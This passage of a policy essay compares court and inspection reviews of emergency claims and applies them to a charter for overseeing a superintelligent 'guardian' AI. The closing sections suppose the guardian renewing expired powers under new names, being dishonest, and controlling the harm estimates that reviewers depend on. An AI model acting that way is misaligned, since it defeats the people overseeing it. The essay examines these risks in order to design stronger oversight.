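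The tariff ended in July anyway, because the law allows it for only 150 days unless Congress extends it (The Procurement Lawyer, *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired*, 2026). The administration then imposed tariffs on 60 economies under a third law. The time limit ended the tariff without anyone having to settle the facts, but it did not prevent a replacement. A charter would need to stop the guardian from renewing an expired power under another name.

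Importers are still trying to recover the Section 122 duties, and a proposed class action filed on 2 December seeks to protect their claims to more than $31 billion (James, 2026, *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*). Any refunds would go to importers, even though consumers may have paid part of the duties through higher prices. If money is this hard to return to the right people, a panel should not assume it can undo a mistaken detention.

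### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the reviewers could find out for themselves | Time taken | Result | Whether it held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Korematsu*, 1944 | Very little beyond the army's account | Over two years from the first removals | Accepted the claim | No; a judge found in 1984 that the government had withheld evidence |
| *Lawless*, 1961 | Publicly known attacks | Four years from the detention | Accepted the claim | Yes, as far as the basic facts go |
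| Greek Case, 1969 | Evidence from witnesses on both sides, with some obstruction | About two years | Rejected the claim | Yes, but the regime stayed in power |
| Iraq inspections, 2002–03 | Conditions at sites; the authenticity of documents | About 16 weeks | Found no banned stocks but left questions open | Yes, but the invasion went ahead |
| *A v Home Secretary*, 2004 | Public evidence; a lower tribunal saw secret evidence | Three years from the first detentions | Accepted the emergency, rejected the measure | Yes; the European Court agreed in 2009 |
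| *Oregon v. Trump*, 2025 | Witness testimony and records at trial | 6 days to the first order, 40 to the last | Rejected the claim on the facts | Yes; the government dropped its appeals |
| *Trump v. Illinois*, 2025 | Little needed for the final ruling | 5 days from the call-up to the first order, 80 to the Supreme Court's | Blocked the deployment on legal power | The ruling was preliminary, but the President ended the deployment |
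| *Learning Resources*, 2026 | Little needed | About a year from the first tariffs | Rejected the tariffs on legal power | Yes; the dispute over refunds continues |

These cases cannot show how often reviewers catch false alarms, because they are famous for something unusual, such as a rejected claim or the discovery of a scandal. Most people who suffer under a false alarm never bring a case to a high court, and governments deal with many real threats without anyone challenging them. Historians learned the truth about *Korematsu* because officials failed to destroy every copy of a report; if they had succeeded, the government would still appear to have told the truth.

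Review can also be too slow. Of the reviewers covered here, only the judges who issued the first orders in Oregon and Illinois ruled on the facts within a week, and both were reviewing street protests that local police could describe. Most of the others took months or years, by which time the pathogen case would be over.

### What a panel could reproduce

Successful review depended partly on access to information. The Greek Commission could question a former prime minister, Oregon's lawyers could demand records, and the inspectors in Iraq could enter buildings and compare documents. In *Korematsu*, another department already had the radio monitors' findings on file, but no one passed them on to the Court. A charter could provide this access by giving reviewers a right of entry, records that the guardian cannot alter, and a rival with access to the same data, much as astronomers and seismologists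 already pool their measurements. These provisions would have to be in place in advance, because a court can take months to obtain a single set of files.

Other conditions depended on the reviewers and the people they reviewed both being human. The British judges could infer from the government's conduct that detention was not strictly necessary, because they knew roughly how officials behave when they are truly afraid of someone. Immergut could compare witnesses' descriptions of a protest with an ordinary understanding of crowds and policing. Murphy knew that an army in a hurry does not wait four months. A panel has no comparable sense of how a frightened or dishonest superintelligence would behave, and more documents would not provide it.

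Rulings on legal power avoid much of this difficulty. A panel can decide whether the charter allows warrantless searches without understanding the guardian, because it only has to understand a text that humans wrote. Humans are also well placed to answer Lord Hoffmann's question about how much harm a society can suffer without its organised life being at risk. But they would first need a reliable estimate of the harm, and in the pathogen case that estimate comes from the guardian.

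Governments also consist of many people, some of whom object. The Justice Department lawyers who drafted the footnote about DeWitt's report failed to warn the Court, but they left papers that helped to clear Korematsu forty years later. A guardian might have no one around it who has the same information and disagrees with it. Its developers could build separate systems for this purpose, but they could not assume that those systems would have a conscience or keep honest records.
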